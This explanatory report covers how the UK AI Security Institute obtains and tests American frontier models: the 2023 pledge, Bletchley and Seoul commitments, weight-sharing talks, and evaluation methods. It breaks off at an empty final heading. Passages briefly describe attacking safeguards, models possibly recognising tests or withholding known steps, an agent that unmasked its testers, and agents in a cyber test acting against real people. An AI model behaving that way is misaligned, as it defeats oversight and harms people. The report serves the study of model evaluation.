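# UK government access to American frontier AI models: the pledge of 2023, the memoranda of 2025 and what officials learned

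## The British institute, the American companies and the ways to examine a model

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given the British government some access to their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the moment), in some cases before releasing them to the public. Scientists at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, test these models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The companies provide access voluntarily, so what British officials learn depends on what each company chooses to show them, and when.

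### Why Britain has to ask

Most frontier models run only on computers that their developers control. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, while the company keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and study the model without the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Britain has no developer at their level. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, counted Britain among the "middle powers" in a technology that the United States and China dominate, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Parliament could in principle make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it has passed no such law, and before a model's release there is no sale to which the condition could apply.

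A government can study some models without asking anyone, because their developers publish the weights, but these open models lag behind the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute tested two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. These figures cover only cyber skills and are measured from public release. An official who relied on open models would therefore be months behind the companies' customers, and further behind the companies themselves, which have their models before release.

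Google DeepMind is a special case because its headquarters are in London. Its founders set up the company there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, dates the first British concern about catastrophic risks from AI to the work of companies like DeepMind, around 2012. The London location makes it easy for officials to meet the researchers and sometimes to hire them, and one of AISI's research directors came from DeepMind. But the American parent owns the models, and no British statute obliges DeepMind, or a laboratory in San Francisco, to give AISI access to its models.

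In return, the companies get some tests that need knowledge only a state has. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ministers argued that only governments can run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) on national security questions, because these draw on very sensitive information. A company that wants to know whether its model would be of real use to a weapons programme has good reason to let in people who know what such a programme needs.

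### From taskforce to institute

The British institute began with a rather different purpose. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described a mainly industrial project, with plans for "sovereign" British capability, pilots in public services and wide adoption of the technology. It presented safety more as a quality the adopted systems should have than as a subject of research.

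In June the three companies promised "early or priority access" to their models, and on 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, as ministers told the UK Parliament. In November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the taskforce's safety research became a permanent AI Safety Institute, while the work on public services and British capability stayed in DSIT. Sunak later explained the reasoning in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

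In the founding paper, DSIT made clear that the institute would have little authority. It wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. DSIT also acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems. Because the companies had made their promise to the taskforce, ministers could say only that they would "seek" the same access for the institute that succeeded it.

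In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would gain a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, disagreed, noting that Sunak's government had asked for research on social bias and the manipulation of opinion. Meyer added that the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. Meyer was right about bias, but the point about control is weaker now, since the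 institute lists among its research areas the control of misaligned systems, the ability of models to copy themselves or evade oversight, and human influence.

AISI has a large budget and staff for a public body of its kind. In 2023 ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The AI Security Institute now says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had tested more than 30 models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026, without stating over how many years.

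In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The memoranda and most of the tests date from when AISI was part of DSIT.

None of these changes gave AISI power over a company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a developer to share a model and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

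Pressure for a legal power grew during 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group in London, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a statutory one, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". But the legal changes under consideration in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) concerned protecting essential services and reporting incidents, not a right to inspect unreleased models.

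### Six levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a login to a copy of the model, and testers with different kinds of access can get quite different answers to the same question. If officials want to know whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory task, such as growing a virus, the most direct test is a trial with people. Two groups without laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for the task, one with the internet alone and the other with the internet and the model, and the testers compare how many in each group succeed. A cheaper substitute is to give the model written problems about experiments that go wrong and have specialists mark its answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

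The shallowest level is the public product. A tester opens the chat application, poses as a beginner and asks why the cells keep dying. If the answer is correct and specific, this step needs no further testing, because any member of the public could get the same answer. A refusal shows that the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful help) worked against one wording on one day, but not whether the model could have answered.

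With a programming interface, software sends the questions, and the tester can usually keep to one version of the model, connect it to other tools and repeat a question thousands of times. Repetition matters because models vary their answers. If a dangerous answer gets past the safeguards once in 200 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, ten tries by hand have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it, while 500 automated tries have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.995^500). Automated testing therefore gives a decent estimate of how often the safeguards fail against the methods tried. When the safeguards hold, the tester still cannot see what the model knows.

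Both are forms of black-box access, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, which counts as grey-box access because it gives a limited view inside the model. If the model chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a failed culture, for example, the tester could see that the right answer was a close second.

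A tester needs a version with reduced safeguards to separate what a model can do from what it will do. The developer might switch off the filters, or supply a copy that it never trained to refuse. This is probably the most useful single addition for the virus question. If novices with the unguarded version do no better than novices with a search engine, the model adds little danger at present, and a filter that sometimes fails is tolerable. If they do much better, public safety depends on the safeguards, and the tester should attack the guarded version to see whether they hold. Tests of the unguarded version alone can't show this, because the public will not get that version. Testers also have to trust the developer that the two versions are otherwise alike.

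Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. Seeing the full reasoning helps testers explain a poor result. If a model gives a novice a faulty protocol, for example, its reasoning might contain the correct step followed by a decision to leave it out, or a remark that the question looks like a test. In either case, the tester should not take the bad answer as evidence of inability. Finding neither is less conclusive, because the written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced the answer.

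Access to the weights, which researchers call white-box access, lets testers examine the model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes three kinds of method that this permits: attacks that exploit the model's internals, attempts to interpret its internal workings, and fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen material. For the virus question, testers could fine-tune the model on laboratory protocols and measure how much more dangerous it becomes. This approximates what a thief with a stolen copy could do, which testers could not learn by questioning the chat application. But testers cannot read a model's knowledge directly from its weights, and failing to draw out a skill does not prove that the model lacks it. Copies of the weights also create a risk of theft, and the companies have refused to hand theirs over. As a compromise, testers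 can run their own procedures on the weights while these stay on the developer's machines. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) includes this "de-facto white-box" access in its scheme, and suggests security clearances for people who examine highly capable models this deeply, because their findings could show others how to misuse a model.

Information about training comes from the company rather than the model. It includes what data the company used, what it filtered out, how it trained the model to refuse requests and what it found in its own tests. An official who learns that the company removed virology papers from the training data knows to check whether the model can recover the missing knowledge with a search tool. Learning of an internal trial in which an earlier version helped novices would be more useful than weeks of outside questioning. But the official has only the company's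 word for this information and cannot check it without the data or the model. A company can also brief a government at length without giving it any of the other levels of access.

Researchers differ on how much access a government needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it yields evidence of how the audited system behaves in practice and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* contends that white-box access and outside information allow far more scrutiny. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since calling black-box access a minimum does not rule out going further. For the virus question, the argument for deeper access looks right whenever the model refuses to answer, because black-box testing then yields no further evidence.

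### Before and after release

If AISI's testers discover before release that a model can help novices through the dangerous step, the developer can still retrain it, strengthen a filter, limit who may use it or hold it back. Ministers value early access for this reason. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records one telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had received Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, before their release and that testers had used them "to identify risks in advance". When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because it feared what Mythos could do to computer networks. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after the announcement.

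After release, a developer has fewer ways to deal with problems. The developer of a closed model can still tighten a filter within hours, but it cannot take back help that the model has already given. If the weights are published, the developer cannot tighten filters on the copies that other people already have. Testing after release is still useful because it examines the product people actually have, which may differ from earlier versions. Some harms also appear only in use, and DSIT planned from the start to draw on usage data and incident reports for research into effects on society.

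How early testers get a model matters about as much as whether they get it before release at all. An automated set of virology questions can run in a day, but a laboratory trial with novices takes at least several weeks. A tester who gets the model a few days before launch is therefore limited to the written questions, however deep the access nominally is. Retraining also takes time. A company warned on the eve of a launch may patch a filter, but it would have to postpone the launch to change the model itself, and no British official can order a delay.

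## What the companies promised from June 2023 to May 2024

The British government announced agreements with AI companies in June 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit that November, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. A simple way to compare them is to ask what a company would have had to do to break each one.

### The Downing Street meeting and the June pledge

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and mentions safety measures that the companies were considering. The three chief executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce. The statement describes the taskforce's job as advancing British AI capability and improving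 public services, and does not mention access to models.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a fuller account some twenty months later. It reports that, after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks. He invited them to the autumn summit and got each of them to agree to give the government their latest models before release, so that the taskforce could test the models for dangers. If that is right, the companies agreed to more at the meeting than Sunak announced three weeks later.

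On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to models for safety work and other research, so that the government could improve its evaluations and learn what the systems might offer and what dangers they posed. That sentence of the speech is the only official text of the pledge. According to TIME, the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant.

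Sunak said "early or priority" access, so a company could keep its word by giving either. Early access means that a tester gets the model before its public release. Priority access only means being ahead of other people in a queue, which can be for a model already on sale. If a company plans a release for 1 March, giving the taskforce a login even on 28 February is early access. If it waits until 2 March and then gives the taskforce higher usage limits than paying customers, that is priority access.

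Even "early" could mean a wide range of times. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs that OpenAI finished building GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly in-house (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). A government tester who received the model at any point in those six months would have had it "early", even if too little time remained for a trial with novices.

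The rest of the sentence is also loose. Sunak spoke of "models", without "all", "new" or "unreleased", so a company could arguably satisfy the pledge with one model of its own choosing. He set no start date or penalty and did not say which body would get access. Clifford told MPs in November that the taskforce would get it, and spoke as if the institute had inherited the promise, although DSIT had not assumed this in the institute's founding paper. A company would therefore have broken the June pledge only by refusing the government any access or treating it like any other customer.

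### What the companies wrote themselves

None of the three companies seems to have published the pledge in its own words. The nearest thing is a letter from October 2023, in which Google DeepMind (2023) described its safety practices at DSIT's request. The company wrote that it was collaborating with the taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers". Structured access usually means that outsiders use a model on the developer's terms, without getting a copy of the weights. The company also mentioned giving such access to "one of our leading models" to build up outside capacity for safety research. It gave no dates and did not mention access before release. In listing its public commitments, it cited voluntary commitments made to the American government in July 2023.

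In its own update for the summit, OpenAI (2023) also reported on the American commitments and left out the British pledge. The omission is a little odd, because OpenAI discussed outside testing before release at length, and a promise of early access for a government would have fitted easily there. Outside experts had examined whether GPT-4 could help with weapons and cyber-attacks, and the Alignment Research Center, a research group, had early access to check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI added that it gave third parties its most capable models through a programming interface, which kept the weights under its control.

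Anthropic came closest to confirming that officials were getting access. In *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), published three days after the summit, it wrote that the institute's experts had already been privately testing models from several laboratories, including its own. It called this the most technically sophisticated government engagement it had taken part in, but did not say whether the models were unreleased or what it had promised for future ones.

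In these documents, at least two of the three companies described some form of cooperation within five months of the June pledge, which makes it hard to argue that the pledge was empty. The documents are much weaker evidence that the companies thought they were obliged to show Britain every new model before launch. Clifford told MPs in November that officials were still negotiating the access agreements with all three.

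### The Bletchley Park statement

The summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two texts. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of frontier AI. The second text came from a smaller session on testing the next day. The governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, along with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google with Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not in this session, which Clifford told MPs the organisers had always planned to limit to like-minded countries, partly because Chinese AI companies have no customers in the West and Western ones have none in China.

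The UK government, as chair, published the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023), which is cautiously worded. The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" that rigorous assessment, before and after release, was critical. Developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, as the leading ones were already doing. Governments "plan" to invest in their own testing and "will plan to" share the results with other countries where people will use the model.

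The word "access" does not appear in the statement. Its strongest passage is about governments, which recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place. These tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but the governments' role covers only models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this gives the United States the job of ensuring that outsiders test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, with other governments helping "as appropriate". Britain, where people use those models but do not develop them, keeps whatever responsibility it already had to protect its citizens and depends on Washington to pass on the results.

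British officials described a much firmer agreement. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, described the testing agreement as "historic". However, in the government's official summary of the summit, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), "landmark agreement" refers to the first day's declaration, which only countries had signed.

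Parliament received three versions of the pledge over the next six weeks. On 8 November Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine companies had agreed to work with governments, including their national security bodies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The next day ministers told both Houses in writing, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and that Britain had "welcomed commitments" from them to let the institute test before release. In December Donelan told the same committee that the companies had "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" to allow pre-deployment testing.

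### A firm promise or a statement of support?

On one reading, nine companies promised at Bletchley to let governments test their next models before release. The best argument for this is that officials kept referring to promises that are not in the summit chair's published statement, so the companies may have made further ones in the room or in private. Sunak spoke of deeper access for Britain in particular, and the written account to Parliament mentions commitments to work with the institute by name. The committee's chair asked Clifford, who had helped to organise the summit and was in a position to know, whether all the developers had signed up to give access to their models. He answered that all nine had.

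On the other reading, the companies agreed that testing was good and that governments should take part in it. The statement's wording and the companies' own remarks support this reading. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, seven of them praised the new body. Altman and Amodei looked forward to working with it, Hassabis was "excited" by the launch, and Microsoft's Brad Smith was committed to supporting it. None of the seven promised to hand over a model before release. Anthropic's review of the summit discussed the declaration and the planned scientific report but did not mention the testing statement.

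Clifford's evidence supports both sides. Asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he replied that the second day's statement showed they had agreed to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing. The statement contains no such agreement. Moments later he called the arrangement "a non-binding agreement between the parties" and said that in theory "they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed that the companies had entered into it in good faith.

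The second, weaker reading is clearly the right account of the published text. The first, firmer reading may still be true of what the companies told ministers, but then the terms of the promise were private, and neither MPs nor the public could check whether a company had kept it. Even under Clifford's version, a company that took its model to the American institute but not the British one would have worked with "governments", and a company that gave testers two days would have allowed testing before release. Launching a next-generation model that no government had tested would break the promise on the firmer reading, but it is hard to think of anything that would break it on the weaker one.

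The difference mattered because ministers were using the agreement to explain why they did not need a law yet. Donelan told the committee that a bill takes about a year to pass, while the next models would arrive within six months. She cited the Bletchley agreement as part of the "tangible action" the government had taken in the meantime. This argument is reasonable if the companies had firmly promised to submit those models, but if they had only expressed support for testing, Britain was entering the next round of releases with little more than the June pledge.

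### The Seoul commitments

The third promise is by far the most detailed. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more organisations by February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, but unlike the earlier promises they set a task with a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company would regard as intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so for a model, it would not develop or release that model.

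Governments have a smaller part. Four of the eight numbered paragraphs give outsiders some role:

- When a company assesses a model's risks, it should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". These might come from independent testers, from its home government or from other bodies that its government thinks suitable.
- When it sets its thresholds for intolerable risk, it should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate".
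- It should share details that are too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, again including its home government "as appropriate".
- It must explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of its models.

The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. AISI could still take part as an independent tester, a trusted actor or a body that the US government found suitable, but the commitments give it no standing of its own with an American company. Google DeepMind's home government is less clear. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as a signatory, which might make Britain the home government of the London laboratory, but the commitments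 themselves list only Google.

The restriction to home governments probably made agreement easier. With Chinese and Emirati companies on the list, few signatories would have wanted a clause that gave every participating government a claim on their models. But the restriction also meant that Britain had co-sponsored a text that put its own testers in a weaker position than Sunak's statement of June 2023 had. The text requires a company to assess a model's risks before release, but not to let any government test the model by then.

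Ministers described the Seoul text more accurately than they had the Bletchley one. The press release mentions input from home governments "as appropriate" and makes no claim about pre-release access. This time the companies also made their own statements. OpenAI, in a safety update published that day, wrote that the commitments aligned "with steps we have already taken", which suggests it did not expect to change much. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments but thought other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary promises were enough, given reports that companies had not provided the access agreed at Bletchley. The department replied that the Seoul agreements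 "speak for themselves".

| | Pledge of June 2023 | Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Nine developers | 16 at first, more later |
| Published form | One sentence in Sunak's speech | Chair's statement | Full text with eight numbered paragraphs |
| Which models | "Models" | The next generation | Frontier models and systems |
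| Role of governments | Britain gets access | Each sees to outside tests of models developed in its country | Home governments advise and receive information "as appropriate" |
| Timing | "Early or priority" | Tests "should" come before and after release | Company assesses risk before release; no date for government tests |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They objected that the model's safety report came late and lacked any substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether AISI had taken part in the testing. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

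The lawmakers' complaint about lateness has little support in the wording, which sets a deadline for safety frameworks but none for reports on individual models. Their complaint about AISI has more support. A company that must explain how governments take part, "if at all", can answer that they do not, but declining to answer does not seem to meet the requirement. The text allows companies to keep sensitive material from the public, but that exception is in a different paragraph. Google DeepMind could reply that the requirement concerns its general process and not each model, and the wording does not rule this out. The commitments do not give anyone the task of deciding which reading is right.

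## How the institute was allowed to examine the models

When Sunak announced the pledge in June 2023, officials did not yet know whether they would get a copy of each model or only a login. According to TIME, the Downing Street team was asking whether Britain could obtain the weights, and whether the models could run on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets. If not, testers would have to connect to a model on the company's own machines, where its staff could watch what they typed. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published the same week as the pledge by the research centre GovAI, questioned whether early access alone would tell the government enough.

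### The request for weights

The government began by asking the companies to hand over the weights, and officials seem to have thought they had a good claim to them. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report, on 7 September, that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". It cited the prime minister's announcement, in which Sunak had not said how deep the access would be. The taskforce was also arranging computing power for fine-tuning and for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Interpretability research requires the weights, but researchers can practise on open models, so the plan does not prove that the taskforce expected to receive OpenAI's weights.

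By the end of September the Financial Times had reported that officials were negotiating to examine the internal workings of the companies' models. The companies were reluctant because access could reveal proprietary information or make them targets for cyber-attacks, according to the summary in Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023). Only Anthropic seems to have commented on the record. According to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, its spokesperson said that sharing weights would have "significant security implications" and that the company was looking at providing the model through an API to see whether that could work for both sides. An unnamed person close to the talks said that the companies' concerns were reasonable and that the technical questions were still unsolved.

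The companies' main worry was theft. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) estimates that training one of the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars, and notes that owners may want to keep the weights even from some of their own staff. A thief with a copy gets the model without paying to train it and can train the safeguards away. The companies had spent millions protecting their own systems, and a copy in London would have given attackers another target, behind defences the companies did not control.

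They also worried about the precedent: if one government got the weights, others would ask for them, "democratic or not", as TIME puts it. This objection would hold even if the British computers were perfectly secure. But other governments could also cite Britain's early access through an interface, which the companies granted anyway, so precedent alone is not quite enough to justify withholding the weights. The difference is that a company can close an account but cannot be sure of getting back every copy of a file.

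Officials then dropped the request. TIME reports that it "quickly became clear" that a chat interface would be enough for the tests they wanted to run, and that officials privately conceded the request had been a mistake. "Quickly" is a slight exaggeration, since the press was still describing weights as a subject of the talks more than three months after the pledge. The technical explanation may well be correct, but officials also had a political motive for giving way, because they thought keeping the companies friendly was more important than winning this argument.

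### How to test on someone else's computer

Without the weights, AISI had to run its tests on the companies' machines, where the companies could read the questions. A company might train its model on them, or adjust it to hide unsafe behaviour in just the situations the testers had tried. Either would raise the model's score without making it safer. This could also happen unintentionally if a log of the tests ended up in the training data for the next model.

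The two sides settled on a compromise, which TIME describes:

- The companies would not keep logs of AISI's tests on their servers.
- They would not require individual testers to identify themselves.
- The testers would not enter classified information into the models.

The promise about logs is the most important of these for the integrity of the tests, and also the hardest to verify, because AISI cannot see what a company records. A year later, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gave non-logging guarantees as an example of how evaluators can protect their work. But companies monitor their customers' use for signs of misuse, and tests on an account exempt from monitoring cannot show how well that monitoring works.

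Testers find it harder to stay anonymous once they give a model tools and let it act by itself. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent into a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. When an agent's model runs on a company's servers, anything the agent reads about the testers also passes through those servers.

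The rule on classified material is a smaller loss than it seems, even though ministers had justified the institute partly by its access to secrets that companies lack. The rule only keeps such material out of the questions. Officials with security clearance can still use what they know when they decide which abilities to test and when they judge how much an answer would help an attacker. AISI says that working out how a model's abilities could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information.

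AISI had to protect the companies' secrets in return. It gives each main company and each pre-release exercise its own code name, and restricts the work to lists of named people who need to know about it.

Engineers have since tried to make these promises unnecessary. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic that used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Each side reviews and approves the program, then encrypts its own material and sends it in. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the result, so the company never sees the questions and the testers never see the weights.

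The tiny pilot used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential tests. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving the work. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher, which a company would not accept for a secret model. By 2026 the method had worked on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The testers were AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's counterpart to AISI. Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

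### Asking about a harmless virus

AISI's testers could not enter classified material, so they needed another way to ask about weapons. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. If a model can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for the harmless virus, he said, "it can do the same thing for the dangerous virus".

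The testers choose a harmless virus that requires laboratory work similar to that for a dangerous one, then ask the model to plan an experiment and explain a failed attempt. The questions contain no secret information and the model is unlikely to refuse them, so the testers can measure its ability without first breaking its safeguards.

The method relies on the assumption that both tasks draw on the same skills and that the model has the relevant knowledge for both. This is plausible for general laboratory technique but less so for anything specific to the dangerous virus. A model that handles the ordinary steps well might fail at the step that stops most attackers, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

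A developer can also create such a gap on purpose, by removing texts about dangerous viruses from the training data while keeping the rest of virology. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open protein models, though further training could undo it. The result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, since these were specialised scientific models, but it shows that a model can be competent in harmless biology without being competent in the dangerous kind.

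The test can also understate the danger. Irving infers success with the dangerous virus from success with the harmless one, but a model that fails with the harmless virus might still know more about the dangerous one, because scientists have usually written more about viruses that kill people. A failure is therefore weak evidence of safety. Harmless questions also don't test the safeguards, so testers have to attack those separately.

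AISI acknowledges that it must validate its substitutes carefully, with evidence and help from specialists. Officials could do this by running an open model on a secure government computer, asking it both the harmless and the classified questions, and checking whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. They would not need any company's permission, but the result might not hold for a closed model with different training data.

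### From handover to report

AISI tests only some models. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it chooses them by their likely risk, which it judges partly by how much computing power went into the training and how widely people will be able to use the model.

AISI does much of its work before the company hands anything over. It designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report, including the kinds of claims it expects to make. It calls this preregistration, after the practice of scientists who publish their plans before collecting data. It does this mainly because time is short, since a release may be imminent when the model arrives. Preregistration should also make it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. For comparison, the testers run the same tasks on public models and give some of the tasks to people.

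The testers try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a step called elicitation. They vary the wording of their questions, connect the model to tools and try to get round its safeguards. They develop these methods on one set of tasks and measure the model's performance on another, because tuning the methods on the test itself would make the model look better than it is.

AISI runs the automated questions first because they take few resources. Another AI model marks the answers using a guide written by specialists, and AISI compares a sample of its marks with those of human experts. Before the Bletchley summit, researchers used 101 microbiology questions to compare models from 2021 to 2023, and found that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent. These tests show trends well, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone, because answering a list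 of exam questions is unlike how people use models in the real world.

In agent tasks, the model has to take actions as well as answer questions. AISI often uses a format from hacking competitions, in which the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text called the "flag". A program can check whether the model has found it, and testers can make the tasks longer and harder as models improve. The practice computer has to be well isolated from real systems. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its test environment.

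Specialists then test the model by hand. Sometimes they follow a scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, and check whether the model helps with each one. At other times they start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. They notice things that an automated test would miss, but they usually try each scenario only once, so one lucky or unlucky answer can mislead them.

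None of this shows how much more a person can do with the model than without it. In an early government project before the summit, the security firm Trail of Bits compared models with human experts on the separate tasks that make up a cyber-attack, and concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of them. The finding rested on the experts' judgement, with no comparison group of people working without a model. Trials with people provide that comparison, and AISI can also use them to work out what score on the quicker tests should cause concern. But they take too long to run for every model and every risk.

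AISI aims to run quick tests on every model it examines and slower ones only if the quick tests produce worrying results. In October 2024 it was piloting three tiers of tests, which it described as an ideal it had not yet reached.

| Tier | What the testers do | When they use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
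| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on the safeguards, some expert probing | When light tests suggest a relevant advance on earlier models | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, possibly trials with people | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard test | Several weeks |

Testing a model through all three tiers would therefore take a month or more. A light test that misses a dangerous ability will also fail to trigger the tests that might have found it. AISI treats this as an unsolved scientific question.

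At the end of testing, AISI reports to the developer, ideally before the model's release. The report might describe an attack that got past the safeguards, or a subject on which the model helps when it should refuse. AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate. The developer may not learn exactly how AISI obtained a result, because it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. In 2024 AISI was still working out how much to share, and how to tell a company about a finding that touches on national security.

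### Which version, and for how long

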